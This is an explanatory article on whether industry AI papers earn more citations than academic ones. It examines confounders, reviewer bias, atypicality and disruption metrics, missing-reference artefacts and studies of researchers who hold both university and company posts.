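Company papers could receive more citations than academic papers without being any better. The two groups differ in subject, conference, publication year and team size, and each of these affects citations regardless of where the authors work. One research team adjusted for most of these differences in about 150,000 conference papers, and industry's citation lead hardly changed. But the adjustment was coarse in places, and companies may cause some of the differences it removed.

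### How a mix of fields creates a gap

Suppose papers in field A average 100 citations and papers in field B average 20, whoever writes them. Companies publish 80% of their papers in field A and the rest in field B, while universities publish 20% in field A and the rest in field B. The company average is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84, and the university average is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 36. Company papers average about 2.3 times as many citations overall, even though company and university papers in the same field average the same number.

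Analysts can remove this gap by comparing papers only within fields. They can also use the field-weighted citation impact (FWCI), which divides a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field and year. In the example, both groups would then score 1.

Normalizing by field works only if the fields are narrow enough. If A is language models and B is grammar, and a database files both under natural language processing, every paper has the same divisor and companies still appear to be ahead by a factor of 2.3. Company papers concentrate on language, vision and the methods behind large models, so a broad classification probably leaves some of this gap in place.

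### Year and timing

Publication year can bias the citation gap in either direction. Suppose that papers from 2015 average 60 citations and papers from 2020 only 15, because they have had less time to be cited. If universities published half of their papers in each year, and companies published 20% of theirs in 2015 and 80% in 2020, university papers would average 37.5 citations and company papers 24. The company average would be about a third lower even though company and university papers from the same year were cited equally.

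Older papers have had more time to collect citations, so many analysts count only those from a paper's first three or five years. This creates a smaller problem. Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021) point out in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* that newer papers usually collect citations faster because the number of papers that could cite them grows every year. That favours whichever group has grown most recently. Comparing papers from the same year avoids both problems.

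Early papers on a topic also tend to be cited more. Cao and Li (2026), in *Constructing BERT Models*, studied 4,208 papers on Google's language model BERT and its descendants, and scored each by its distance from the original in the chain of citations. Later generations received fewer citations, especially over the longer term, even after controls for publication year, field, venue and company authorship. Timing is a mediator, one of the ways in which a company affects citations, if companies are often first because only they can afford to build the first version, but it is a confounder if they are first because they hired people who already worked on the topic.

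### Adjusting for several differences at once

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) covers papers from more than 50 AI conferences between 1995 and 2020 and sorts them into industry, academic and mixed papers. It uses a copy of the Microsoft Academic Graph from late 2021, when only papers up to 2018 could have three full years of citations, so the main results describe the period before GPT-3.

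Before any adjustment, industry papers from 2015 were 74% more likely than academic ones to be among the most-cited 10%. Liang and colleagues then fitted mixed-effects models to 149,303 papers to predict the logarithm of each paper's citations in its first three years. Models of this kind add a separate number, called an offset, to the predictions for each group of papers.

In the full model, the offset is 0.014 for industry papers and −0.170 for academic ones. The difference of 0.184 means that industry papers have about 20% more citations (e^0.184 = 1.20). The table shows the lead over academic papers as the controls are added.

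| Controls | Industry lead | Mixed lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 63% |
| Team size | 22% | 51% |
| Team size, seniority, year | 21% | 41% |
| Team size, seniority, year, subfield | 20% | 39% |

The 21% in the first row assumes that the industry offset without controls is −0.038. The published table gives +0.038, which would make the lead 30%, but the plus sign is almost certainly a misprint. The three offsets add up to zero in every other column, and here they do so only if the number is negative. The same column in the five-year table also has a minus sign. With the corrected number, the controls explain almost none of the industry lead, rather than the third that the printed number would suggest.

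These percentages assume natural logarithms, though the paper doesn't specify the base. With base-10 logarithms, the leads after controls would be 53% and 112%. The table's measure of fit implies that the logarithms scatter around the model's predictions with a standard deviation of about 1.2. A typical paper would therefore be within a factor of about 3.4 of its prediction with natural logarithms, or about 17 with base 10, which is implausibly large for three years of citations.

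A lead of 20% is much smaller than the earlier finding that company papers at five AI conferences average 3.3 times as many citations as academic ones. Much of the difference arises because the 20% comes from a model of the logarithms of citation counts, which describes ordinary papers much better than famous ones. For example, three papers with 1, 10 and 100 citations have a mean of 37, while averaging their logarithms gives a typical value of 10. If the top paper had 10,000 citations instead, the mean would rise to 3,337 but the typical value only to 46.

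This also helps to explain a contradiction in the paper. Liang and colleagues write in one place that the advantage of mixed teams "goes away" after controls, but in the table above it only shrinks, from 63% to 39%. In a version of the table that uses raw citations over five years, controls reduce mixed papers' lead over academic papers from 20 citations to 11, while industry papers' lead goes from 17 to 18. Mixed papers therefore lose their advantage over industry papers in raw counts, which depend heavily on the most-cited papers, but keep it in logarithms. They stay ahead of academic papers on both measures.

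The five-year logarithmic model gives an industry lead of about 19% both before and after the controls. This table also has errors in its last column, where the control values belong to the raw-count table. Read literally, they would mean that each extra author multiplies a paper's citations by 15. The team offsets still look sound because they add up to about zero.

The models do not control for a paper's exact conference, its country or the computing power it used. The five subfields are also broad. Machine learning includes both NeurIPS and much smaller conferences, and the list puts ICML, a leading machine learning conference, under computer vision as well. If companies prefer the most prestigious conferences in each subfield, part of the 20% reflects where they publish. Country could also explain part of it if American papers receive more citations regardless of who writes them and company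 papers are more often American.

The seniority controls are the authors' average h-index and the years since their first papers. They only roughly account for the possibility that companies hire researchers who already have many citations.

### Team size and computing power

In the full model, each extra author is associated with about 8% more citations, so a paper by eight people has about 37% more than a similar paper by four. Team size matters most for mixed papers, partly because larger teams are more likely to include both company and academic authors by chance. If one AI author in ten worked for a company and teams formed at random, 18% of two-author papers would be mixed, compared with 57% of eight-author papers. Large teams would often be mixed even if companies contributed nothing to their success, so an analyst should control for team size.

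But companies can also make teams larger. A company might assign three engineers to a professor's project, and their work might lead to a better experiment and a widely cited paper. Comparing that paper only with others by equally large teams hides what the company contributed by enlarging the team. Controlling for team size cuts the mixed lead from 63% to 51%, but nobody can tell from these data how much of the fall is a proper correction and how much is over-controlling, which removes an effect the company caused.

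Computing power raises the same problem. Suppose papers with a large computing budget average 50 citations and the rest average 20. If 60% of company papers and 20% of university papers have a large budget, the averages are 38 and 26. Comparing papers with equal budgets removes the 12-citation gap, just as comparing within fields did in the earlier example. But if the companies paid for the computing, their spending caused the gap.

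Computing power seems to explain only part of the gap. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading language conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to find the graphics processors (GPUs) each paper reported, and measured computing power as the number of GPUs multiplied by their theoretical top speed. Papers with company involvement reported more computing power, even after controls for year, conference and topic.

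More computing power went with modestly higher citations. Among 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023, using ten times as much computing power went with a citation ranking 3.5 percentile points higher among papers of the same topic and year (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8), after controlling for factors including conference, topic, team size and the number of organisations involved. In a smaller sample, also controlling for the authors' earlier citations and their institutions lowered the estimate from 3.1 to 2.7 points.

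In the same study, ten times the computing power went with about 19% more citations in a model of the logarithm of citations and 61% more in a model of raw counts. The first figure better reflects ordinary papers, while famous papers have more influence on the second. If company papers used three times as much computing power as academic ones, the 19% figure would imply a company lead of about 9% in citations, a little under half of the 20% that Liang and colleagues found. This comparison is rough because the two studies cover different periods and conferences.

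The true share could be larger, since the measure is crude. Only 38.5% of the papers reported both the type and number of processors. The measure also leaves out how long the processors ran, so an afternoon's test counts the same as a month of training on the same machines. Errors like these usually make a relationship look weaker than it is. Chen and colleagues present their results as associations, not causal effects.

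Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, by contrast found no significant difference in how much computing power academic and industry papers used. They studied papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Papers that used more computing power received more citations.

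That finding is fragile. Hao and colleagues labelled papers by the senior author's employer, so many papers with both academic and industry authors counted as academic, and fewer than 17% of the papers stated how many processors they used. They also surveyed first authors and could compare 140 of the answers with the papers. Of these authors, 46% reported using more processors than the paper stated, and 15% reported using fewer. Elsewhere, they describe industry as dominant among institutions with the most computing power.

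### Comparing papers from the same venue

Company papers also tend to appear in more highly cited venues. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) compares venues by the average number of citations their papers have after two years. The overall distributions for academic and industry papers are very similar, but academic papers are over-represented in the lowest quarter and industry papers in the highest.

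Comparing papers from the same conference controls for venue, but the comparison also reflects the reviewers' choices. Suppose that company and university papers are both spread evenly across quality scores from 1 to 10. Reviewers accept university papers that score 8 or more, but accept company papers that score 7 or more because they trust the company's name. The conference then takes 30% of the university papers, with an average score of 9, and 40% of the company papers, with an average of 8.5. If citations followed quality, the accepted company papers would receive fewer citations on average, although the two groups are equally good overall.

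Statisticians call this collider bias. It arises when an analyst looks only at cases that passed a filter, and two factors each help a case to pass. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of two unrelated diseases that seem negatively related among hospital patients, because either one can put someone in hospital. In the conference example, quality and a company name both help a paper to get in, so papers with the company name can be accepted at lower quality.

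Sun and colleagues note that acceptance at a prestigious conference probably brings extra citations in itself. If so, reviewers who favour companies would widen the gap between all company papers and all university papers, because more company papers would receive that boost. But they would narrow the gap within each conference by accepting weaker company papers, so lenient reviewing alone can't explain why company papers have a higher mean than university papers at the same conferences.

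### Do reviewers favour company papers?

The best-known test is *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017), which randomly split the reviewers for a conference on web search and data mining into two groups of 121. One group reviewed single-blind, with the authors' names and affiliations visible, and the other reviewed double-blind, with them hidden. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, though 47 ended up with only three reviews.

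Tomkins and colleagues used the blind reviewers' scores to estimate each paper's quality, then tested whether sighted reviewers were more likely to recommend certain papers than that estimate would predict. They classed a paper as from a "top company" if at least one author was from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook, and 90 papers met this definition. Tomkins and Heavlin worked at Google.

| Paper has an author who is | Odds of a positive recommendation multiplied by |
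|---|---|
| At a top company | 2.10 |
| Famous | 1.63 |
| At a top university | 1.58 |

The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a paper of a certain quality had a 25% chance of a positive recommendation, its odds would be 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 2.10, the estimate for top companies, raises the chance to about 41%. That estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3 to 3.4. Papers written mostly by academics did no better or worse than others, so the advantage seems to come from a few prestigious names rather than from companies in general.

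Visible names also affected which papers reviewers bid for, that is, which ones they said they wanted to review before papers were assigned. Sighted reviewers bid for 19.9 papers on average and blind reviewers for 24.9. (The paper reports this as a 22% fall, but it is 20%.) Sighted reviewers also favoured papers from top universities and companies. Google papers may therefore have received high ratings from sighted reviewers partly because people who like Google's work had chosen to review them.

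Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, found a more serious problem in the statistical test. Two blind reviewers give only a rough estimate of quality, and at WSDM the correlation between their scores was just 0.38. If papers from top companies really are better on average, and a company paper and another paper get the same middling score from the blind reviewers, the company paper is more likely to have been underrated. Sighted reviewers who cared only about content would tend to rate it higher, and the difference would appear in the test as an effect of the company's name.

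In simulations without any bias, the test could find bias half the time or more, instead of the intended 5%. Letting reviewers see authors' names when they bid on papers could also cause false alarms. Stelmakh and colleagues propose comparing the sighted and blind reviews of each paper directly, which avoids estimating its true quality. They don't claim that the WSDM reviewers were unbiased. The WSDM result is still suggestive, especially for famous authors, since Tomkins and colleagues list earlier studies that found larger effects for them. But it doesn't establish how much a company's name helps a paper.

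The experiment also does not show how many more company papers were accepted, because it ended before the reviewers discussed the papers and the organisers made their decisions.

### Double-blind review and preprints

Many conferences now hide authors' names from reviewers. WSDM and the machine learning conference ICLR both began doing so in 2018. Sun and colleagues compared ICLR's reviews before and after the change, ranking papers by their authors' earlier citations. Scores fell for the most prestigious third and did not change significantly for the rest. Acceptances barely changed, probably because ICLR accepted about half of all papers, by the researchers' definition of acceptance, and most of the affected papers would have been accepted anyway.

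Elsewhere, hiding names has helped less prestigious authors a little. *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022) describes a study by Smirnova and colleagues of a policy that encouraged authors to anonymise their papers. Acceptances rose by 5.6% for low-prestige authors and fell slightly for high-prestige ones. Neither that study nor the ICLR one looked at companies separately, so their results concern prestige rather than company papers.

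Preprints partly undo author anonymity, because a reviewer can find the paper and its authors online. Authors seem to have taken this into account at ICLR, where the share of papers that went online after the conference's decisions rose from 12% in 2017 to 55% in 2018. The other 45% in 2018 were online before the decisions. Even without a preprint, the text can contain clues to who wrote it. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that identified authors correctly in 40–50% of cases, and in 80% for people with at least 100 earlier papers. A large company team that describes its own well-known system would be easy to recognise.

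*Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) reports a study in which 48.6% of reviewers correctly identified the authors. If half the reviewers knew that a paper came from a top company and the WSDM estimate were right, the paper's average chance of a positive recommendation would be 33% instead of 25%, so double-blind review would remove half of the advantage.

### Fame, publicity and software

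Readers can see who wrote a published paper, and Liang and colleagues suggest that people may cite papers from large companies because they "seem more reliable". A large company's publicity can have a similar effect. Cao and Li summarise earlier research in which papers that were free to read or spread on social media attracted more citations.

Small advantages can also compound. The review article *The present and future of peer review* makes this point about biased decisions, and it also applies to citations, because researchers often find papers through other papers' reference lists. If a famous name brought a paper 10% more citations in each of ten rounds, and these gains compounded, the paper would end up with about 2.6 times as many citations as it would have had otherwise.

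The evidence that fame alone explains the industry lead is weak. At the five AI conferences that Färber and Tampakis examined, industry and academic papers had the same median, and most of the industry lead came from papers far above it. Fame should lift nearly every paper from a famous company. The pattern therefore fits better with a few exceptional papers than with a general advantage from the company's name, unless the typical company paper is weaker and the name makes up for it.

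Some of those exceptional papers describe software. Liang and colleagues used citation measures to compile lists of leading papers, which include PyTorch, a toolkit for building neural networks that came largely from Facebook. Researchers who use PyTorch usually cite its paper, whether or not they learned anything from the text. Universities can produce such papers too, and the lists also include Caffe, an earlier toolkit from Berkeley. But the software needs years of maintenance, and a company can more easily pay engineers to do that.

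Citations to software are little evidence that a paper's ideas are better, but they do reflect a useful contribution, so removing them would understate what companies give to the field. A simple count does not distinguish them from citations that come only from a famous name, which reflect no contribution. Researchers could separate the two by reading the sentences in which later papers cite a work and noting whether the citing paper uses its software, builds on its method or only mentions it in passing.

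## Novelty and disruption

Citation counts can't show whether companies or universities do the more original work, because a paper can collect thousands of citations by improving a familiar method, while an original idea can go unnoticed for years. To measure originality in large sets of papers, researchers use two other scores, both calculated from reference lists. Atypicality measures how unusual a paper's mix of sources is. The disruption index measures whether later papers cite a work instead of its sources or together with them.

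University papers score higher on atypicality than industry papers, but the two main comparisons of disruption in AI contradict each other. These comparisons cover papers published up to 2020 and 2021.

### How atypicality works

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) introduced the measure in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, a study of 17.9 million papers from all sciences. They took every pair of works in a paper's reference list, noted which two journals the works came from, and counted how often that pair of journals occurred in all papers published that year. They then shuffled the citations between papers at random many times, keeping the number of references and citations of each paper the same, to see how often chance would produce the pair. Each pair of journals gets a z-score:

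z = (actual count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation after shuffling

If a pair occurs 40 times, and the shuffled versions average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, its z-score is −3. A negative score means the pair is rarer than expected by chance.

A paper with many references has many z-scores. The median describes how conventional the paper is overall. The novelty score is the 10th percentile, which cuts off the most unusual tenth of the paper's pairs, so a lower value means more novelty. Liang and colleagues reverse the sign so that a higher number means more novelty, as do the figures below.

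### The academic lead in novelty

Liang and colleagues applied this measure to about 205,000 AI conference papers, using the same kind of model and controls as for citations. The table shows the offset for each type of team.

| Controls | Academic | Mixed | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 5.1 | −15.6 |
| Team size | 11.8 | 2.4 | −14.2 |
| Team size, seniority, year | 12.4 | 1.2 | −13.6 |
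| Team size, seniority, year, subfield | 9.5 | 2.0 | −11.5 |

The controls explain only about a fifth of the gap between academic and industry papers, reducing it from 26 points to 21. Differences between subfields are larger, with robotics papers scoring 46 points higher than language papers, more than twice the remaining gap between academia and industry.

Liang and colleagues write that mixed teams are the most novel before any controls, and that academic teams overtake them once the model includes team size. But the first row of the table shows academic teams ahead from the start, and the table is almost certainly right. Adding team size should change the gap between two groups by the difference in their average team size times the effect of one extra author (3.06 points). The printed gap between academic and mixed teams widens from 5.4 to 9.4 points, which implies that mixed teams average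 about 1.3 more authors, close to the 1.1 implied by the citation model. If the text were right and the first row's labels were swapped, mixed teams would need to average almost five more authors.

Papers by mixed teams resemble industry papers, with many citations, high disruption and little novelty, when the first and last authors both work for companies. They resemble academic papers when both work at universities. The last author's affiliation seems to matter most for novelty. Papers with an industry first author and an academic last author are the most atypical of the four combinations.

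Academic AI papers are more novel than industry papers but less cited. Liang and colleagues find this paradoxical, since Uzzi and colleagues found that novelty predicts citations. In the Uzzi study, however, the large benefit came from adding a few unusual pairs to an otherwise conventional reference list. Papers that did this had a 9.1% chance of being among the most-cited 5%, while papers with unusual pairs and a less conventional list had a 5.3% chance, hardly better than average. Academic AI papers are both more atypical and less conventional than industry papers, so their modest citation counts are less surprising.

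### Originality or applied work?

Universities publish more than companies on medicine and law, so they would tend to score higher on atypicality even if their ideas were no more original. A paper scores high when it cites journals or conferences that are rarely cited together. For example, a paper on training a standard neural network to find tumours in scans scores high if it cites both machine learning conferences and radiology journals, while a paper on a new kind of network scores low if it cites only the leading machine learning conferences.

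The most atypical papers in Liang and colleagues' data partly fit this account. Judging by their titles, five of the top ten are about using AI in other subjects: chest X-rays, water flow, crops, the legal liability of technology companies and nanoscale imaging. The other five include technical work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Controlling for subfield doesn't solve the problem, because the classification puts two medical imaging conferences, MICCAI and MIDL, in the same subfield as general computer vision.

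Evidence from other sciences is mixed. *New and atypical combinations* (Fontana, Iori and colleagues) tested the measure on 230,854 physics papers and found that it overlaps with interdisciplinarity. The overlap is partial, since Uzzi and colleagues found that only 40% of journal pairs from different disciplines scored below zero.

Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019) found some support for the measure in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*. They used a service where experts recommend biomedical papers and tag them with labels such as "new finding". When a revised version of Uzzi and colleagues' score rose by one standard deviation, the expected number of "new finding" tags rose by 7.5%. The effect is small, and citing habits in biomedicine differ from those in AI, but the result suggests that the score captures more than a mixture of disciplines.

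Applying a method to a new subject can also be original. U-Net, a network that university researchers designed to outline structures in biomedical images, tops Liang and colleagues' combined ranking of citations, disruption and novelty. Its design later spread well beyond medicine. A fairer test of originality would compare company and university papers on the same application, such as medical imaging, to see whether the academic lead persists.

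### How the disruption index works

For a given paper, let a be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and c the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. The index is:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

The disruption index, D, runs from −1 to 1. If 30 later papers cite only the paper being scored, 50 cite both it and its references, and 20 cite only the references, D = (30 − 50) / 100 = −0.2. The paper is mildly consolidating, meaning that later authors mostly treat it as an addition to earlier work. If 900 papers instead of 20 cited only the references, the score would be about −0.02. As *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) explains, the number of papers that cite only the references keeps most scores close to zero.

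In *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) argue that the disruption index measures relative innovation, in particular whether a paper displaces its own most-cited reference. A paper can therefore score high by giving a new answer to an old question, much as light bulbs replaced candles.

### Two opposite results

Liang and colleagues find that industry papers have an average disruption score 42% higher than academic papers. This evidence is weaker than their evidence on novelty because it compares raw averages, and their models with controls cover only citations and novelty. They report p < 0.001, but their t-value of 2.75 gives a p-value of about 0.006 and a wide 95% confidence interval, roughly 12% to 73%. Because most scores are close to zero, a 42% lead may also be tiny in absolute terms, such as 0.014 against 0.010.

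Their ten most disruptive papers include those on PyTorch, the transformer and Adam, a widely used algorithm for training neural networks. People who use such tools cite them but not the earlier work behind them. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023) reports a similar pattern among highly cited classics, where new methods tend to have higher disruption scores than new theories and results. Company papers may lead partly because companies publish more methods and software.

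Oddly, though, the list contains only famous papers. Under the plain formula, an obscure paper gets the maximum score of 1 if a single later paper cites it and nobody cites its references. A famous paper rarely gets near 1, because thousands of people cite its references. Liang and colleagues may have left out little-cited papers or multiplied the index by citation counts, as some versions do, but they mention neither. If the averages are also weighted by citations, industry's lead in disruption partly reflects its lead in citations.

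Chow and Poon, then students at the University of Hong Kong, found the opposite. After statistical adjustment, academic papers had a 10.3% chance of being among the most disruptive tenth of their year, compared with 7.8% for both mixed and industry papers. Two other findings fit this result better than they fit Liang and colleagues'. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) finds that highly atypical papers are the most likely to be disruptive across science, so one would expect academic papers to lead on both measures. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of studies, includes one in which AI researchers became less disruptive after moving to industry.

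### Why the results might differ

Both results could be correct, because one group can have a higher average while the other has a larger share of its papers in the top tenth. Suppose 10 of 100 academic papers score 0.30 and the other 90 score −0.03, while 8 of 100 company papers score 0.30 and the other 92 score −0.02. The company average is then higher, at 0.0056 compared with 0.003, even though academic papers are more likely to score 0.30.

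The samples also differ. Liang and colleagues study recognised AI conferences, while Chow and Poon include every AI article and preprint in OpenAlex, many of which have few citations and can score very high by luck. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) point out that a paper with three citations scores 0.33 if two of the citing papers ignore its references. When they reanalysed data from a study in *Science*, Iraq and Nigeria ranked as the most disruptive countries. More than half of their papers had positive scores, compared with 27% of China's. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index reflects citing habits in small or underfunded research systems. If universities publish more papers in little-read journals than companies do, the same effect could produce the academic lead in Hong Kong.

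*AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) notes that the length of a paper's reference list also affects its disruption index by construction. Suppose each later paper that cites a work has a 5% chance of also citing any one of its references. If the work has 10 references, 60% of those later papers will cite none of them. If it has 40, only 13% will. The shorter list makes the same work look far more disruptive, so conference papers with tight page limits aren't directly comparable with long journal articles.

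Publication dates and citation periods can also distort the comparison. Chow and Poon limit this problem by using a five-year window and ranking papers by year, but Liang and colleagues don't specify a period for counting citations. In their data, disruption rises sharply after 2010. If their average pools many years and companies published a larger share of their papers in later years, companies would score higher on disruption for that reason alone.

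Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that growth in the number of citations distorts the index. The Economist explains that as there is more research to cite, the average score should fall even if papers are just as original.

### Papers with missing references

The most serious problem is missing data. If a database has no references for a paper, it can't show later papers citing those references, so b and c are zero. Once one later paper cites the work, the index is a / a = 1, the highest possible score.

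*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a well-known 2023 study by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, which had found that science was becoming less disruptive. A bug in plotting software had hidden perfect disruptiveness scores in that study's charts, though the averages included them. In SciSciNet, a database built from the Microsoft Academic Graph, 97% of papers with a perfect score had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 of these papers and found that 93 did have references. When they removed papers with no recorded references, the decline disappeared.

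*Nature* published a version of the critique in August 2026, together with a reply. In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) found that the decline persisted when they applied the critics' own exclusions and statistical model. They also objected that SciSciNet contains editorials, obituaries and children's books, which have no references to record. They argued against removing every paper without references, because some founding works really cite nothing.

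The dispute is about whether science has slowed down, and a comparison of companies and universities doesn't depend on the answer. Both sides agree that SciSciNet is missing many references. Liang and colleagues used the Microsoft Academic Graph, which SciSciNet is built on, and Chow and Poon used its successor, OpenAlex. In presenting their results, neither team explains how it treated papers without recorded references.

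Even a few such papers could affect both results. If 2% of academic papers wrongly scored 1, the academic average would rise by about 0.02, which could easily exceed the true difference between the groups. In a computer science database, Holst and colleagues found that 11% of papers from 1970 to 2010 scored 1, and 85% of those had no recorded references. Papers scoring 1 would fill the top tenth of such a sample. Records have improved since then, but the academic lead in Hong Kong is only 2.5 percentage points. It could disappear if universities publish more often than companies in journals whose references the database misses.

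Calculating both measures for the same papers, leaving out those with no recorded references, could settle the conflict. Some of the data already exist from *Using the Disruptive Index to Benchmark Innovation in AI Research*, for which Lau and Lau collected references, citations and affiliations for 16,202 papers from four leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2024. Average disruption fell in 2021 and rose in 2023 and 2024, though the newest papers had had little time to be cited. Lau and Lau compared institutions by university ranking, but did not compare companies with universities.

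## The same researchers in universities and in companies

The comparisons of citations, novelty and disruption so far are between papers by different groups of people. If companies hire researchers whose papers were already widely cited, company papers will be cited more even if the company adds nothing. Controlling for seniority and past citations removes only the part of this selection effect that those numbers capture.

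Suppose one researcher's university papers get 50 citations each, another's get 10, and either researcher would get 20% more citations for a paper written at a company. The first writes one university paper and four company papers, and the second writes four university papers and one company paper. The company papers average 50.4 citations and the university papers 18, a lead of 180%. Comparing each researcher's company papers with their own university papers gives the correct answer, 20%, for both researchers.

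Economists have studied researchers who hold university and company posts at the same time, and researchers who leave a university for a company. Among researchers with both posts, company papers have a citation advantage far smaller than the raw gap between company and university papers. This evidence covers papers published before 2018. Researchers who leave for a company see an early citation gain that fades or turns into a loss, based on job moves up to about 2020.

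### Companies hire people who are already cited

Jurowetzki and colleagues followed 60,701 AI researchers. About 89% had spent their whole recorded career in academia, 3% had spent it in industry, and 8% had moved from academia to industry. The company researchers published the fewest papers per year, but their papers averaged twice as many citations as those of academics. Those who moved had the most publications and the highest average citations.

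Those averages include papers that the movers wrote after they left, so we can't tell from them whether the citations or the company job came first. Jurowetzki and colleagues therefore also estimated how a researcher's record affects the chance of moving, and found that researchers with a higher average impact were more likely to leave.

Jurowetzki and colleagues returned to the question in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), which uses OpenAlex data and finds that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions are the most likely to leave for companies. Sanders and Schneier's essay *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on the same subject, which estimated that a top-cited researcher with about five years' experience was 100 times as likely to leave for a company within a year as a ten-year veteran with average citations. This figure comes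 from a statistical model and compares researchers who differ in both experience and citations, so it reveals little about the effect of citations alone. A hundredfold difference is also possible when moving is rare for everyone. If 0.05% of the average veterans left each year, 5% of the young, top-cited researchers would.

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses data on 150,000 computer science researchers to compare authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Since the groups were similar beforehand, the publication itself probably attracted the employers. Women who were students or postdocs were more likely to get a tenure-track university post after a publication,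 while the effect on moves to top firms was larger for men.

So part of the citation lead exists before a company pays for any research. These studies don't show how large that part is, because measuring it requires papers the same person wrote at a university and at a company.

### One researcher, one year, two employers

For *I, Google* (2023), Yue, then a doctoral student at Harvard Business School, searched the Scopus database for papers on which an author from one of 16 leading AI conferences listed both a university and a company. The search found 3,965 such researchers. The database that Färber and Tampakis used contained only 18 papers with a dually affiliated author, so it had evidently missed most second employers.

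For each researcher, Yue kept every journal and conference paper from the years in which that person published a paper with a dual affiliation. In 2018, for example, Joelle Pineau, a professor at McGill University who also worked at Facebook, published a paper with industry colleagues on whether results in deep reinforcement learning can be reproduced. In the same year, Pineau published papers with university colleagues on cancer treatment in mice, a smart wheelchair and the ethics of dialogue systems. These university papers are the comparison group for the company paper.

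Yue estimates a regression of this form:

Y = f(β × company share + γ + δ × controls)

Y is an outcome for one paper, usually its FWCI over the first five years. The company share runs from 0 to 1, with a dual affiliation counting as half. γ has a separate value for each researcher in each year, and it absorbs whatever is the same across all of that person's papers that year, such as talent, reputation and general interests. The controls include the university, the number of authors, and the experience and past citations of the co-authors. The function f depends on the model.

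The coefficient β is the difference between a paper with a company share of 1 and one with a share of 0. 5% of the papers have a share of 1 and 56% have a share of 0, so for most company-linked papers the estimated gain is a fraction of β.

Yue's sample contains 77,847 pairs of a paper and a researcher, though Yue describes them as 77,847 papers. A paper by two dual-affiliated researchers appears twice, so the sample has only 62,036 different papers. Citation counts are available for the 47,411 pairs with papers published before 2018, because later papers had not yet had five years to collect citations.

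Yue's August 2024 CV lists the study as in preparation for submission to *Management Science*, so its numbers may change.

### How the gap shrinks

Yue begins with a raw comparison of papers at leading AI conferences. Papers with corporate involvement, defined as a company share above one half, average 115 citations in five years, 202% more than the average of 38 for papers without it.

The citation gap is smaller among researchers affiliated with both a university and a company. In the years when they hold both affiliations, their company papers average 17 more citations than a baseline of 24, a lead of 70.8%. When Yue compares papers by the same researcher in the same year, the estimated lead ranges from about 12% to 45%.

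| Comparison | Papers | Company papers | Measure | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, all researchers | Leading AI conferences | Share above 0.5 | Average citations | 202% |
| Raw, dual-affiliated researchers | All journals and conferences | Share above 0.5 | Average citations | 70.8% |
| Same researcher, same year | All journals and conferences | Share of 1 against 0 | Mostly FWCI | 12–45% |

The differences between rows can't be attributed to selection alone, because the rows differ in other ways. The second row covers a different set of researchers from the first and a different set of papers, which includes less prestigious venues. In the third row, Yue replaces raw citations with FWCI and the cutoff with a continuous share. The averages in the second row also don't fit the regression sample, whose overall average of 21.2 citations is lower than the baseline papers' average of 24.

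Yue's regression on raw citations is a closer match for the second row. It puts the company lead for the same researcher in the same year at 5.1 citations instead of 17, with a wide 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 12.

Yue plausibly attributes most of the 202% lead to selection, but the evidence comes largely from changing the sample. Among dual-affiliated researchers, Yue's log model gives a coefficient of 0.179 when controlling only for year, and 0.109 after adding a term for each researcher in each year. On this measure, selection accounts for 39% of the lead among these researchers, who all have company ties.

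### What the percentages mean

Yue uses four models for the main estimate, all with the same researchers and controls.

| Model | Estimate for a company share of 1 | Reported as |
|---|---|---|
| Average FWCI | +0.81 on an average of 2.99 | 27% |
| Logarithm of 1 + FWCI | +0.125 | 12.5% |
| Poisson model | +0.370 | 45% |
| Percentile rank by FWCI | +0.035 | 3.5 points |

The Poisson model, a standard tool for counts, multiplies the expected number of citations by e^0.370 = 1.45. Famous papers strongly influence its estimate.

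The 12.5% figure understates the gain in citations. Yue adds 1 to each FWCI before taking the logarithm, because a paper with no citations has an FWCI of 0, which has no logarithm. A coefficient of 0.125 therefore multiplies 1 + FWCI by 1.13, not FWCI itself. The median paper in the sample has an FWCI of 1.04, so 1 + FWCI rises from 2.04 to about 2.31. Its FWCI rises to about 1.31, a gain of about 26%, which is close to the 27% of the first model.

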